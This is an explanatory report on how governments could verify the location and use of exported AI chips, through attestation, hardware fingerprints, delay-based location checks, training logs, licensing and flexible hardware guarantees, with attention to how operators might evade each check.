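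Researchers with physical access have extracted keys from server processors that Nvidia's GPU attestation relies on, and SecurityWeek reports that this let them break the attestation. Intel (2025) replied that its products are still not meant to withstand such attacks, and AMD, the other main maker of these processors, took the same view. Neither company had changed its position in 2026, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, and AMD planned no firmware updates. Academic designs often exclude physical attacks too. *PAL*M* (2026), a method for attesting to properties of large AI models, assumes that the H100's hardware is trustworthy and does not consider physical attacks.

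Those results concern the processors beside the AI chip. Tee and Happel (2026) write in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with physical access might be able to extract the key inside the GPU as well, though they do not report that anyone has done so.

An operator that copied a chip's key could leave a decoy in the approved data center and ship the real chip abroad. The decoy would sign every fresh random number correctly. Nvidia could revoke the certificate, but only if someone discovered the theft. But the operator would have to copy a separate key for each chip it diverted, without ruining the chip. It might be willing to spend thousands of dollars trying, since each chip is worth about $30,000.

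A decoy that uses a chip's stolen key would pass the remote check, but an inspector who asked to see that chip would discover the substitution.

### Seals and better-protected keys

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes making AI chips tamper-evident, so that an attempt to get inside and extract the key leaves a permanent mark. CNAS considers this potentially good enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Between visits, the verifier would rely on the chip's signatures. At each visit, inspectors would check a random sample of enclosures for tampering to see whether the verifier had been right to trust those signatures.

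The enclosure has to let out around 10 kilowatts of heat from an eight-chip server. Technicians also have to open it to reach faulty parts, so an honest data center will have some broken seals every year, and a dishonest one can hide a few more among them. A regime would need rules for repairs, such as requiring the operator to keep the failed part for the next inspection. An operator can also use a stolen key until inspectors find the broken seal on their next visit.

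The other hardware response is to protect keys better in future chips. CNAS would start with chips that show evidence of tampering and work toward chips that resist it, which would reduce the need for inspections. In January 2024, it estimated that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years of serious effort. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still listed protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge. As of August 2025, Nvidia had not claimed to provide that protection. Its white paper, updated that month to cover Blackwell, kept sophisticated physical attacks out of scope. Better protection in later chips won't help those already sold, because a firmware update can't rebuild the circuits that hold a key.

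### Recognizing a chip without a key

Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by its manufacturing flaws instead of a stored key. No two chips are exactly alike, and the small differences affect how fast their parts work. A program can measure these differences and produce a fingerprint. The maker would run the program on every chip before sale and record the results. Later, a trusted server would have the chip run it again and compare the new fingerprint with the record.

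The program makes parts of the chip compete for access to a shared counter. An H200 has 132 processing units, and in each unit one thread (a single sequence of instructions) repeatedly reads the counter and adds one to it. The value each thread reads shows its place in the order, which differs from chip to chip.

If the program always produced the same fingerprint, the operator could store it, move the chip and send the stored copy. The server therefore sends a new number, called a seed, each time. The seed determines which threads take part and how long each one waits. Like the random number in attestation, it makes old replies useless.

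Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 H200s rented through a cloud marketplace. They ran it ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each chip and seed, they treated eight runs as the maker's record and the other two as later checks, and matched each check to the closest fingerprint on record. They averaged the results over the possible ways of dividing the runs. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval, 97.3 to 99.5 percent). When they ran the check twice and kept the better match, accuracy rose to 100 percent (98.5 to 100 percent), which is the basis for their claim of "up to 100%" accuracy in small-scale tests.

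Two other projects found similar differences by timing how quickly each processing unit reads from memory. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) compared two chips of the same model. Their average delays were almost identical, but the patterns across the units differed enough for a classifier to tell the chips apart every time. Part of the difference may come from which two of the 144 units on each chip are switched off. There are only 10,296 possible pairs, so many chips in a group of a million would share that part of the pattern. Alpay and Alpay also reached 100 percent accuracy, but they compared one chip from each of two different models, which is a much easier task.

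### What a larger test would need to show

A data center with 8,000 chips would be a much harder test of the method than the 24 chips were. If the verifier treated every misidentified chip as a possible substitution, the single-run error rate of 1.2 percent would produce about 96 false alarms in each round of checks. The two-run result had no errors, but its confidence interval still allows an error rate of 1.5 percent, or 120 false alarms per round. To show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below *p*, a test needs about 3/*p* independent trials without an error.

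| Error rate per check | False alarms per round, 8,000 chips | Error-free trials needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 8 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | about 1 | 30,000 |

These trials should come from many different chips, because repeated runs on the same few show little about how often two chips look alike. Twenty-four chips form 276 pairs, while 8,000 form about 32 million. If the operator found a remaining chip that closely enough resembled a missing one, it could let that chip reply for both.

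A larger test would also have to follow the same chips over time. Tee and Happel want to know whether fingerprints survive shipping, restarts and changes in temperature. *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation* (2026), which deals with reprogrammable chips, warns that temperature, supply voltage and aging can all alter such fingerprints. Alpay and Alpay ran one GPU at full load for six hours and found that its fingerprint barely changed, which is encouraging, but AI chips stay in service for years.

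Security is harder to test than accuracy. An attacker must not be able to simulate the chip, or to run the program faster than expected. The second condition matters if the verifier also uses the reply time to locate the chip. Making a 2.9-second run 1 percent faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal in optical fiber to travel almost 3,000 kilometers and back. Tee and Happel expect security testing to take several rounds of attack and repair, preferably informed by the maker's knowledge of the chip's design. They also suggest keeping many different fingerprinting programs, some of them unseen, so that an operator who defeats the known ones still risks failing the next check.

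Registering one chip for five years of daily checks would also take nearly 12 hours, because it requires about 1,825 unused seeds with eight runs for each, as in the experiment. The verifier would then have to keep the records secret, because anyone who stole them could answer for every chip on file. Attestation avoids this problem because the verifier needs only public keys.

*CPU-Auth* (2026), a study of fingerprinting for ordinary processors, describes hardware fingerprints as inherently less secure than a dedicated component for storing keys, but cheaper and easier to deploy widely. The same seems true for AI chips. A fingerprint could be a useful second test alongside the signature, since a decoy with a stolen key would also have to imitate the chip's physical behavior. Chips already sold were not registered at the factory, but inspectors could register them during a visit after confirming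 each chip's identity.

### Relying on the maker

All of this assumes that the maker is honest and careful with its keys. Nvidia puts the private key into the chip, issues the certificate, signs the firmware and publishes the reference values. If it kept copies of private keys, or if a thief or a government obtained the master key it uses to sign certificates, a counterfeit could pass every check. If Nvidia signed firmware that contained a hidden function and published reference values for it, the measurements would match. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential software on many servers, calls the maker the "Endorser", the standard term, because the maker vouches for the hardware.

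Having a second organization repeat the checks removes only part of the dependence on Nvidia. Intel runs its own verification service, and its documentation describes the two companies' services as independent verifiers, but Nvidia still runs the service that holds the GPU's reference values. Outsiders may not even know what those values cover, which is what the forum user who set out the steps was asking. They can confirm that a chip runs the firmware Nvidia released, but they need other evidence to tell whether that firmware does only what Nvidia describes.

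This may be acceptable for US export enforcement, because Nvidia is subject to US law and the government can demand its records. But Nvidia has a commercial interest in not finding that its customers have diverted chips. A rival state would have much less reason to trust an American company, or any chipmaker that another government could compel to cheat.

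## How can reply times show where a chip is?

An AI chip can sign a message anywhere, but its reply can't travel faster than light. A verifier can put a trusted computer, called a landmark server, at a known place and have it time the chip's signed reply. If the reply arrives quickly, the chip must be nearby. This method is called delay-based location verification. It is often called ping-based verification, after the short "ping" messages engineers use to test a connection.

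The method is older than the export controls on AI chips. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, pings are already used to check data sovereignty, meaning that data stays in the country where the law requires it to be. The first detailed proposal to locate AI chips this way was Brass and Aarne's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. It concludes that chip makers could probably do this with software alone, using the security hardware already in their chips.

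### From time to distance

Suppose a landmark server sends a chip a random number and receives the signed reply *t* milliseconds later. Preparing the reply takes at least *p* milliseconds, so the signal spent at most *t* − *p* milliseconds traveling. It had to go there and back, so

distance ≤ *c* × (*t* − *p*) / 2

where *c* is the speed of the signal. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in optical fiber. Each millisecond of round trip therefore allows a distance of 150 km in a vacuum, or 100 km in fiber.

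If a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur receives a chip's reply within 5 milliseconds of sending a request, the chip is at most 750 km away, even if the signal traveled at the speed of light in a vacuum and the chip needed no time to prepare its reply. The chip can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. But it could be in Singapore, which is only about 300 km away, so the check would not show that the chip had stayed in Malaysia.

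The verifier can always safely set *p* to zero, which only makes the circle larger. A larger *p* makes the circle smaller, but is safe only if no operator could prepare the reply in less time than *p*. If the verifier allowed 10 milliseconds for signing and the operator signed in five, the chip could be up to 750 km outside the circle.

Congestion slows some replies more than others. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned outline that draws on interviews with seven professors (not Brass and Aarne's report of the same title), suggests pinging the chip about 20 times and keeping the fastest reply. Every reply gives a valid upper limit on the chip's distance, and the fastest gives the tightest. If several landmark servers do this, each limit defines a circle around its server, and the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap.

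### A slow reply proves little

A fast reply rules out every place outside the circle, but a slow one rules out very little because the operator can add delay and the internet adds plenty of its own. Brass and Aarne describe a message from Moscow to New York that might pass through several European cities, covering 11,050 km instead of 7,500. They found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. By the formula, a chip that took 350 milliseconds to reply could be anywhere on Earth.

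Many internet geolocation methods use reply delays to estimate where a machine probably is. An operator can mislead them by delaying its replies to some landmark servers more than to others. Brass and Aarne cite experiments by Gill and colleagues (2010) in which added delay moved the apparent location by up to 1,000 km with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection. Nvidia's own location software may have a similar weakness. Modern Diplomacy's *Nvidia Develops Location-Tracking Tech to Combat AI Chip Smuggling* (2025) reports that the software estimates a chip's country from delays, much as other internet geolocation tools do.

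For export enforcement, Brass and Aarne propose checking only whether a chip could be in a restricted country. The verifier sets a time limit for each site and treats any chip that replies later as unverified. For Kuala Lumpur, the limit could be about 12 milliseconds, because Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 1,900 km away. An operator that delays replies can therefore only make its own chips fail the check.

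The closer a chip is to China, the nearer a landmark server must be to show that the chip is outside China. Brass and Aarne used real ping times to work out what a landmark server in Osaka could establish. A message from a data center in Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds each way. At the speed of light in fiber, that puts the data center within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. A message from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds, which allows 4,848 km and rules out very little. If the check instead assumes the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit for the Tokyo data center grows to about 1,400 km. That just reaches Shanghai, so a chip that really is in Tokyo would fail the check. Brass and Aarne expect that assuming the vacuum speed would often fail chips that are where their owners say they are, perhaps more than half the time. A landmark server in Tokyo would solve this problem for chips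 in Tokyo.

### Which speed to assume

Only the speed of light in a vacuum gives a limit that nobody can beat. Radio and laser links through air or space carry signals faster than fiber, so an operator could use them to beat a limit based on fiber speed. Brass and Aarne doubt that this would be practical, partly because the signal loses time when it switches between fiber and radio or laser. The fiber limit is probably good enough against most smugglers.

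The unsigned outline proposes a tighter limit. Landmark servers would ping one another to measure how far messages usually travel in a given time, and the limit would be a curve that about 95 percent of the measured distances fall below. This would make the circles smaller, but about one pair of servers in twenty would be farther apart than the curve allows. An operator could also get messages to travel farther in a given time than the curve allows by leasing "dark fiber", an unused cable that avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet. Brass and Aarne estimate that a line between Kaliningrad, Russia, and Gdańsk, Poland, would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month.

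Dark fiber cannot make replies arrive faster than the fiber limit allows. Even through a perfectly straight cable, a signal would take 25 milliseconds to travel from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur and back. A regime could use the curve to choose which sites to examine more closely and the fiber limit to decide whether a chip passes.

### Why not use satellite positioning or IP addresses?

A satellite receiver can usually find its position to within 3 to 100 meters, according to Brass and Aarne, while delay-based methods are accurate to within 10 to 1,000 km. But the receiver has to report its position, and the operator can feed it false signals. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, and researchers have built equipment to fake them for about $200. In 2013, a team from the University of Texas used fake signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong.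 Data center walls may also block real signals.

The European satellite system Galileo can authenticate its signals, and the unsigned outline suggests that data centers near a restricted border could install antennas to receive them. Authentication makes a signal hard to forge but doesn't necessarily stop someone from recording it in one place and replaying it in another.

A location check based on an IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet, is even easier to fool. Krishnan, Smith and colleagues (2026) note in *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* that operators can easily mislead it with a VPN or proxy, which makes traffic appear to come from somewhere else. In delay-based verification, the landmark server measures the reply time, and sending traffic by a longer route only makes the chip look farther away.

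A reply time places a chip only within a circle that may be hundreds of kilometers wide. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), which draws on an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, compares location checks for chips to Find My, Apple's service for locating lost devices. The comparison is misleading for delay-based checks, because Find My shows a device on a map. The lack of precision benefits operators. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that the check would reveal neither the chip's exact location nor what the customer was doing with it.

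### What the tests have shown

Engineers have already built what Avellar and Grunewald call a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the prototype's landmark servers ran on Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs on Google's machines. A verifier may be able to rent landmark servers instead of building them. Neither account gives the prototype's accuracy.

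In June 2026, Alpay and Alpay, whose hardware fingerprints the previous section described, published measurements of GPUs they had rented. They first timed replies between a GPU server that was supposedly in Sofia and 30 computers at known places. The tightest limit put the server within 3,168 km of one of those computers. This ruled out nine false locations, including New York and Mumbai, but not Reykjavik. They report rejecting 9 of 11 decoys but list only ten.

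Alpay and Alpay did better with RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices, or probes, with registered positions. For a server with a B200, a recent Nvidia chip, 169 probes returned times. One recorded a reply in under a millisecond, which is physically impossible from its distant registered position, so they discarded it. The times from the other 168 placed the server within 44 km of its claimed data center and ruled out all 11 decoy locations. The nearest probe had a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which at the speed of light in fiber means the server was at most 79 km away.

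For an older V100 chip, 167 landmarks placed the server within 270 km of its declared site and again ruled out all 11 decoys. The result was less precise because the nearest useful landmark gave a circle with a 298 km radius. A landmark server in Gdańsk might rule out Kaliningrad, about 100 km away, with a 79 km radius, but not with a 298 km one.

These measurements show that ordinary internet connections can support a useful check when a landmark is close. The unsigned outline cites similar results for Europe, where Kohls and Diaz (2022) located machines to within about 100 km using 80 landmarks. But Alpay and Alpay did not test an operator that was trying to cheat, and in the test where they named the decoys, nearly all were on other continents. A smuggler is more likely to move chips to a neighboring country. Alpay and Alpay's probes also timed a connection to the server, not a reply signed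 by the GPU.

### What the landmark servers would cost

Avellar and Grunewald write that developing the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, citing Brass and Aarne for both figures. Brass and Aarne's report contains only the under $1 million figure, which covers the whole scheme, including several years of upkeep. They thought several dozen landmark servers at most would be enough. The $2.5 million to $12.5 million range matches another IAPS estimate, which Transformer reports as 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 each a year.

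| Estimate | Landmark servers | Yearly cost of each | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brass and Aarne | Several dozen (taking 50) | $2,000–6,500 | $100,000–325,000 |
| IAPS, as reported by Transformer | 100–500 | About $25,000 | $2.5–12.5 million |

Brass and Aarne call their server prices "extremely tentative" and add $1,500 to $3,000 per server for installation. The number of servers a regime needs depends on how close its sites are to restricted countries. They expect a few servers to be enough for each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, but parts of Asia and Eastern Europe might need one for each major city.

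Even $12.5 million a year would buy only about 400 AI chips at $30,000 each. But the estimates in the table cover only servers. Investigating chips that failed the check would also require staff, and could easily cost more than the servers.

### Relays

In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) objects that operators can route pings through proxy networks or disable them "with relative ease". A proxy can answer an ordinary ping, but it can't produce a chip's signature. If the operator put a relay computer in Kuala Lumpur and the chip in Shenzhen, the relay would have to send the random number to Shenzhen and wait at least 17 milliseconds for the signed reply, which is over the 12-millisecond limit. Hoefer is right that pings are easy to disable, but the verifier would then receive no reply.

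A relay could work if the verifier timed the wrong component. Most GPUs cannot handle network messages, so the server's main processor does. If the GPU signed once at the start and the main processor then answered the timed pings alone, the reply times would locate the main processor. The operator could leave that processor in Kuala Lumpur and ship the GPU to Shenzhen. To prevent this, the GPU has to sign every timed reply, and the main processor should only pass messages on. Signing delays each reply, so the verifier has to accept a larger circle of possible locations or know how quickly the chip can sign.

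Alpay and Alpay argue that a proxy can't stand in for a chip because it can't reproduce the chip's hardware fingerprint. But they measured the fingerprint and the network delay separately. A machine near the landmark server could answer the timed messages and pass on a fingerprint from a GPU abroad. Taking the fingerprint lasts about 2.5 seconds, so an extra 20 milliseconds would hardly be noticeable. They record both results in one certificate, but this doesn't prove that both results came from the same place.

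*Proof of Cloud* (2025) counters relays differently, by combining the processor maker's attestation with evidence from a security chip that the cloud provider has certified. This can show a customer that its program runs on one of the provider's machines. It is less useful when the provider is the operator under suspicion.

### False landmarks and stolen keys

An operator could also break into a landmark server and make it report false times. Brass and Aarne cite research by Jiang and colleagues (2021) in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks moved the estimated location by about 700 km. The unsigned outline recommends a calculation that tolerates false times from some landmarks and suggests using attestation to protect the landmarks' software.

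If the verifier relies on a time limit, even one false landmark server could be enough to make a distant chip appear nearby. For example, a compromised server in Kuala Lumpur could report a 2-millisecond reply from a chip in Shenzhen, while honest servers elsewhere report 40 milliseconds or more. These times would not contradict each other, because a nearby chip can also reply slowly. The verifier should therefore require fast replies at several landmark servers close to the site, preferably run by different organizations. It can also have inspectors check where those servers are and whether anyone has opened them.

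Timing does not help against a stolen key, because a decoy at the approved site could use the key to send valid replies quickly. The fingerprints that Tee and Happel propose could expose the decoy, but the fingerprinting program runs for seconds, which makes it hard to combine with a reply limit of a few milliseconds. The verifier could run the checks separately, using the fingerprint to identify the chip and the signed reply to locate it, but different machines could then answer each check. An inspector could settle this by examining the chip at the site.

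### Chips that do not reply

Avellar and Grunewald point out that the check would miss chips that smugglers divert before installation, such as from a warehouse or while still in a crate. To catch this, an export license could set a deadline for each chip's first reply. In the Super Micro case, servers allegedly went to China in the spring of 2025. The replicas could not have replied in the chips' place, so a deadline of 60 days after delivery would have raised an alarm by about mid-July, a month before the company's audit.

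An honest buyer may also miss the deadline, for example because its building isn't finished. It could then declare where the crates are and let inspectors open a random sample. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft bill on securing exported chips, lists on-site audits and ping-based verification as alternative ways to comply, but only the audits would work for stored chips.

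Some operators keep sensitive machines off every outside network (an "air gap"), so no remote landmark server can reach them. The verifier could put a sealed landmark server inside the site to record the chips' replies, and inspectors could collect the records on their visits. The reply times would show that the chips were close to the sealed server, but the inspectors would still have to confirm that nobody had moved it. If the operator refused to allow this, the verifier would have to rely on inspections alone.

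Chips may also stop replying for innocent reasons, such as a new firewall setting. If 1 percent of the chips at an 8,000-chip site were out of service at any time, 80 would be silent without any wrongdoing. An operator that diverted another 80 could blame faults for those too. The unsigned outline therefore proposes requiring operators to report resales and retired chips, and raising an alarm only after suspicious results have persisted for hours or days.

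Each chip has its own key, so the verifier can also see which chips are not replying. Repaired chips start replying again, while a diverted chip stays silent or replies too slowly. If 80 chips had not replied for a month, the verifier could ask to see those 80. Inspectors choosing at random from the whole site would have to examine about 300 chips for a 95 percent chance of finding even one missing. As with other failed parts, the operator would have to keep any chip that could no longer sign until inspectors had checked it against the maker's records.

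## Can the chip itself show or limit what it is used for?

An operator whose 8,000 chips sign correctly and reply quickly from Malaysia may still be using them for something the rules forbid. Use is harder to verify than location because the same chip can do permitted and forbidden work using the same operations. For example, it can serve customers in the morning and train a prohibited model in the afternoon.

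Rules on use often turn on the size of a training run. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would ban runs above 10²⁴. For many language models, the size of the run is roughly

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the numbers inside the model and the tokens are the words and word fragments in its training data. Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind trained in 2022, has 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

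A run of that size is spread across thousands of chips, so a verifier has to know which chips worked on the same model and for how long. An operator can try to hide this by making one run look like many smaller jobs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a RAND analysis of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. In theory, its developers could have made the run look like 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP each.

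Ansari's paper describes 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware and rates how close each is to use. The ratings are Ansari's judgment of published work, not the results of tests.

### Counting operations

The simplest option is to meter the chip's use. H100s already have counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, traffic between chips and power consumption, and firmware could sign the totals and report them every month. But engineers designed these counters for debugging, and other software can reach them through the firmware. Ansari considers them the cheapest way to meter use and the easiest for a hostile operator to defeat.

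Even a correct total would be little evidence of what a busy site had used its chips for. In a year of heavy use, 8,000 H100s perform about 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. The operator could have used all of that to answer customers' questions, or part of it for a prohibited run, and the total would be the same. It would rule out a prohibited run only if the chips had been idle more than 99 percent of the time.

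Other counters could help distinguish AI training from other work. Ansari reports that researchers have trained software to recognize AI training from power use, network traffic and how busy the processors and memory are, with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. At that rate, the software would misclassify about 50 jobs a month at a site that runs 1,000. Nobody has systematically tested the method on operators who disguise their training as something else.

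### Signed records of what ran

Attestation, as Nvidia's customers use it, covers a chip's firmware and settings. Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, want to extend it to the work the chip does. Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe EQTY's method in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Keys inside the server's main processor and GPU sign a record of the software loaded at the start, together with a temporary key. The temporary key then signs all the code and data that the operator loads for training. The operator gives its full logs to an auditor, who checks them against the signatures, which would not match an altered file.

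This exposes the operator's code and data to the auditor. Petrie and Aarne suggest that software on the server could eventually apply the rule itself and sign a certificate that the job had passed, so the auditor would never see the model.

The main weakness is that the operator doesn't have to use the recording software. It could record a permitted job on Monday and run a prohibited one on Tuesday without recording it. The verifier would therefore need records that account for all of a chip's work, and could use a meter to check that they do. If the meters at a site show 10²⁶ FLOP for the year, the signed records should add up to 10²⁶. This check resembles nuclear material accounting and has the same main difficulty. A gap of only 1 percent would be 10²⁴ FLOP, enough for a run at the limit, and crashed jobs and faulty chips could easily cause a gap that large at an honest site.

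In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne wrote that Nvidia's early version of confidential computing worked only within a single server. Nvidia has since been extending its checks to whole racks, but a large training run may fill hundreds of them. Petrie and Aarne expect signed records to be fairly quick to introduce but probably insecure against a sophisticated operator with physical access to the hardware. They think this level of security may be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break the system. For verification between rival states, they would add tamper evidence, separate sensors and intelligence agencies looking for attempts to cheat.

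### Shavit's scheme

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a scheme in which the chip keeps a log whether or not the operator wants a record. It is the clearest early design that needs both inspectors and code on the chip. It has three steps:

1. As a chip works, its firmware occasionally takes a snapshot of the model weights (the parameters) in its memory. It computes a hash of the snapshot and stores it, or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
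2. Inspectors choose chips at random from a registry, examine them and collect their logs.
3. The operator shows that a declared training run produced each snapshot. It hands over a transcript of the run, with the code, the settings, the data in order and the weights it saved along the way, and the verifier replays parts of the run.

To replay a segment, the verifier loads one set of saved weights, trains on the data listed next, and checks that the result agrees with the next saved set. The two will differ slightly because chips round numbers and add them in varying order, so the verifier has to allow a small tolerance. Hashes match only when the weights are identical, so the verifier checks the logged hash against the weights the operator saved, and uses replay to test whether those weights came from the declared run.

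Replaying the whole transcript would take as much computation as the original training. Suppose the transcript has 1,000 segments and a tenth of them are false. Replaying 30 at random would give the verifier a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false segment, using 3 percent of the run's computation. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the replay would occupy 1,000 H100s for about nine days. If only one segment were false, the verifier would probably miss it.

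The replay also needs a computer that both parties trust, since the operator won't send its model to a rival and the verifier won't rely on the operator's machines. Zero-knowledge proofs would remove this need because they can show that a calculation is correct without revealing its contents, but Shavit considered them too inefficient at this scale. The scheme relies on a neutral cluster that both parties agree on.

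### Why a small sample can catch a large run

Inspectors do not have to find the whole run. One chip with an unexplained snapshot is enough, and a large run has to leave snapshots on many chips. Suppose the run needs *H* FLOP, each chip performs *r* FLOP per second, and the run lasts *t* seconds. The operator then needs

*N* = *H* / (*r* × *t*)

chips. If inspectors sample *n* of the *C* chips in the registry, and every chip in the run has logged at least one snapshot, the same formula as for missing chips gives

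probability of detection ≈ 1 − (1 − *N*/*C*)ⁿ

The operator's best strategy is to use few chips for a long time. A group of 317 H100s could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in a year at their full rated speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each. If they were hidden among 100,000 chips, a sample of about 725, less than 1 percent of the total, would have a 90 percent chance of including at least one of them.

| Size of run | H100s needed for a year | Sample for 90%, from 100,000 chips | Sample for 90%, from 1 million chips |
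|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 3,170 | 72 | 725 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 317 | 725 | 7,260 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 32 | 7,260 | 72,600 |

The number of chips inspectors must sample to detect missing ones depends on the share missing and hardly at all on the size of the site. But a training run of a given size uses a smaller share of a larger stock, so the sample needed to detect it grows with the stock. The scheme suits rules about the very largest runs. Enforcing a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP when the world has millions of chips would require tens of thousands of inspections a year or more.

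The table assumes that the operator runs its chips at full rated speed and waits a year for its model. Real training typically runs at 40 percent of rated speed, so the run would need two and a half times as many chips, and a sample less than half as large would be enough. To finish in three months, the operator would need four times as many chips as that.

### How an operator could defeat the scheme

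The most serious open problem is that an operator might forge a transcript, recording a smaller or more innocent training run that appears to lead to the same weights. According to Ansari, existing methods for checking transcripts rely on rules of thumb, and nobody has proved them secure.

Work other than training also leaves numbers in a chip's memory. A snapshot from a weather forecast won't match any training run, so the operator has to explain it some other way, and a dishonest operator could claim that a snapshot of a prohibited model came from a weather forecast. The verifier might be able to check the claim by rerunning part of the forecast, but would need a method for each kind of work.

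The scheme also misses unregistered chips and chips that do not run the logging firmware, including older ones. An operator could try to replace the firmware during a prohibited run and restore it afterwards, so inspectors have to examine the sampled chips for tampering as well as read their logs. The firmware records past use that inspectors could not otherwise see on the chip, and their visits give the verifier a way to check logs that the operator might have altered.

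### Limiting the links between chips

A regime could also try to make large training runs impractical. Chips that train a model together have to exchange updates to its weights, so slow links between groups of chips would slow a large run without affecting smaller jobs. Ansari describes one such proposal, which grew out of a BIS request for comment. Chips could communicate freely within an approved group, or "pod", but at less than 1 gigabyte per second with chips outside it.

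For a model with 70 billion parameters, one full exchange of updates is about 140 gigabytes. Sending that much data would take 140 seconds over a single link running at 1 gigabyte per second, compared with less than a second over the fastest links inside a server. Conventional training exchanges updates at every step, often every few seconds, so the delay would make it impractically slow.

Newer training methods exchange updates much less often. The sites that jointly trained INTELLECT-1, a language model, synchronized only once every 38 minutes. At that interval, a 140-second exchange would add only about 6 percent to the training time. Researchers don't yet know whether such methods can match the best conventional training, but the methods make a limit on link speed a less reliable barrier each year. Nobody has published an analysis of what speed limit would stop the largest training runs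 without harming scientific computing.

Chips with such limits built in do not exist, and Ansari rates them as speculative. Limits imposed through a data center's cables and switches are closer to being usable, and inspectors could check them by looking at the equipment.

### Licenses that run out

CNAS proposes a security module on each chip that stops the chip from working unless the chip has a valid operating license, which the maker or a regulator renews periodically. Ansari describes a more detailed design by James Petrie, in which the chip generates a random number and the licensing authority signs a license containing that number, so the operator can't reuse an old license. Each license allows a set amount of computation. Once the chip has used that amount, it introduces errors into its own calculations, which makes it useless until the next license arrives.

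RAND has suggested a milder version, in which a chip with an expired license runs at 1 percent of its normal performance. The idea has a commercial precedent, since Intel already sells some processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

Licensing would make chips that stop responding less of a problem. If each chip needed a new license every month to run, one that smugglers had disconnected from the network would stop working within a month. The operator could still collect licenses at the approved site and forward them to chips abroad, so the authority should renew a license only after the chip has passed a location check.

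An allowance limits how much computation a chip performs, not what the computation is for. An H100 performs about 10²¹ FLOP in a month of heavy use. A site with 8,000 chips, each with an allowance of that size, could still put 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP into one model. Petrie and Aarne suggest renewing allowances only on evidence that the chips' recent work followed the rules. Auditors would then need the signed records or logs described above, but an operator that refused to provide them would lose the use of its chips.

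CNAS thinks makers could add an early form of licensing to exported chips through a firmware update, but this would rely on the protection those chips already have. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack in which someone replaces the firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks the maker's signature. A chip without a defense against this may accept the replaced firmware. Petrie's design would scatter about 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each controlling a piece of essential logic, so that an attacker would have to defeat many of them. Together they would take up 0.5 percent of the transistors on an H100. Ansari doubts that circuits so small would have room for defenses against voltage attacks and eavesdropping on power use.

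### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious proposal, usually called flexHEG, would put metering, signed records and licenses into one device. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe a "guarantee processor" that sits between the AI chip and everything outside it, with the processor and chip sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the study.

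Suppose several governments agreed that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP without their approval. The guarantee processors in a cluster would encrypt the traffic between their chips and authenticate one another's messages, which would let them identify the chips working on the job. Each would count its own chip's operations and add them to a running total for the model. They would stop the training near the limit unless the operator had a license signed by the required governments. If the operator only wanted to prove compliance, the processors could sign a statement that the run had stayed below the limit, without giving the exact figure or revealing the model.

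The governments could later change the rules by signing new firmware. The guarantee processor could, for example, require an update every three months and block the chip if none arrived. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its keys. It would also blow tiny fuses to permanently disable the AI chip if the parties had chosen that option.

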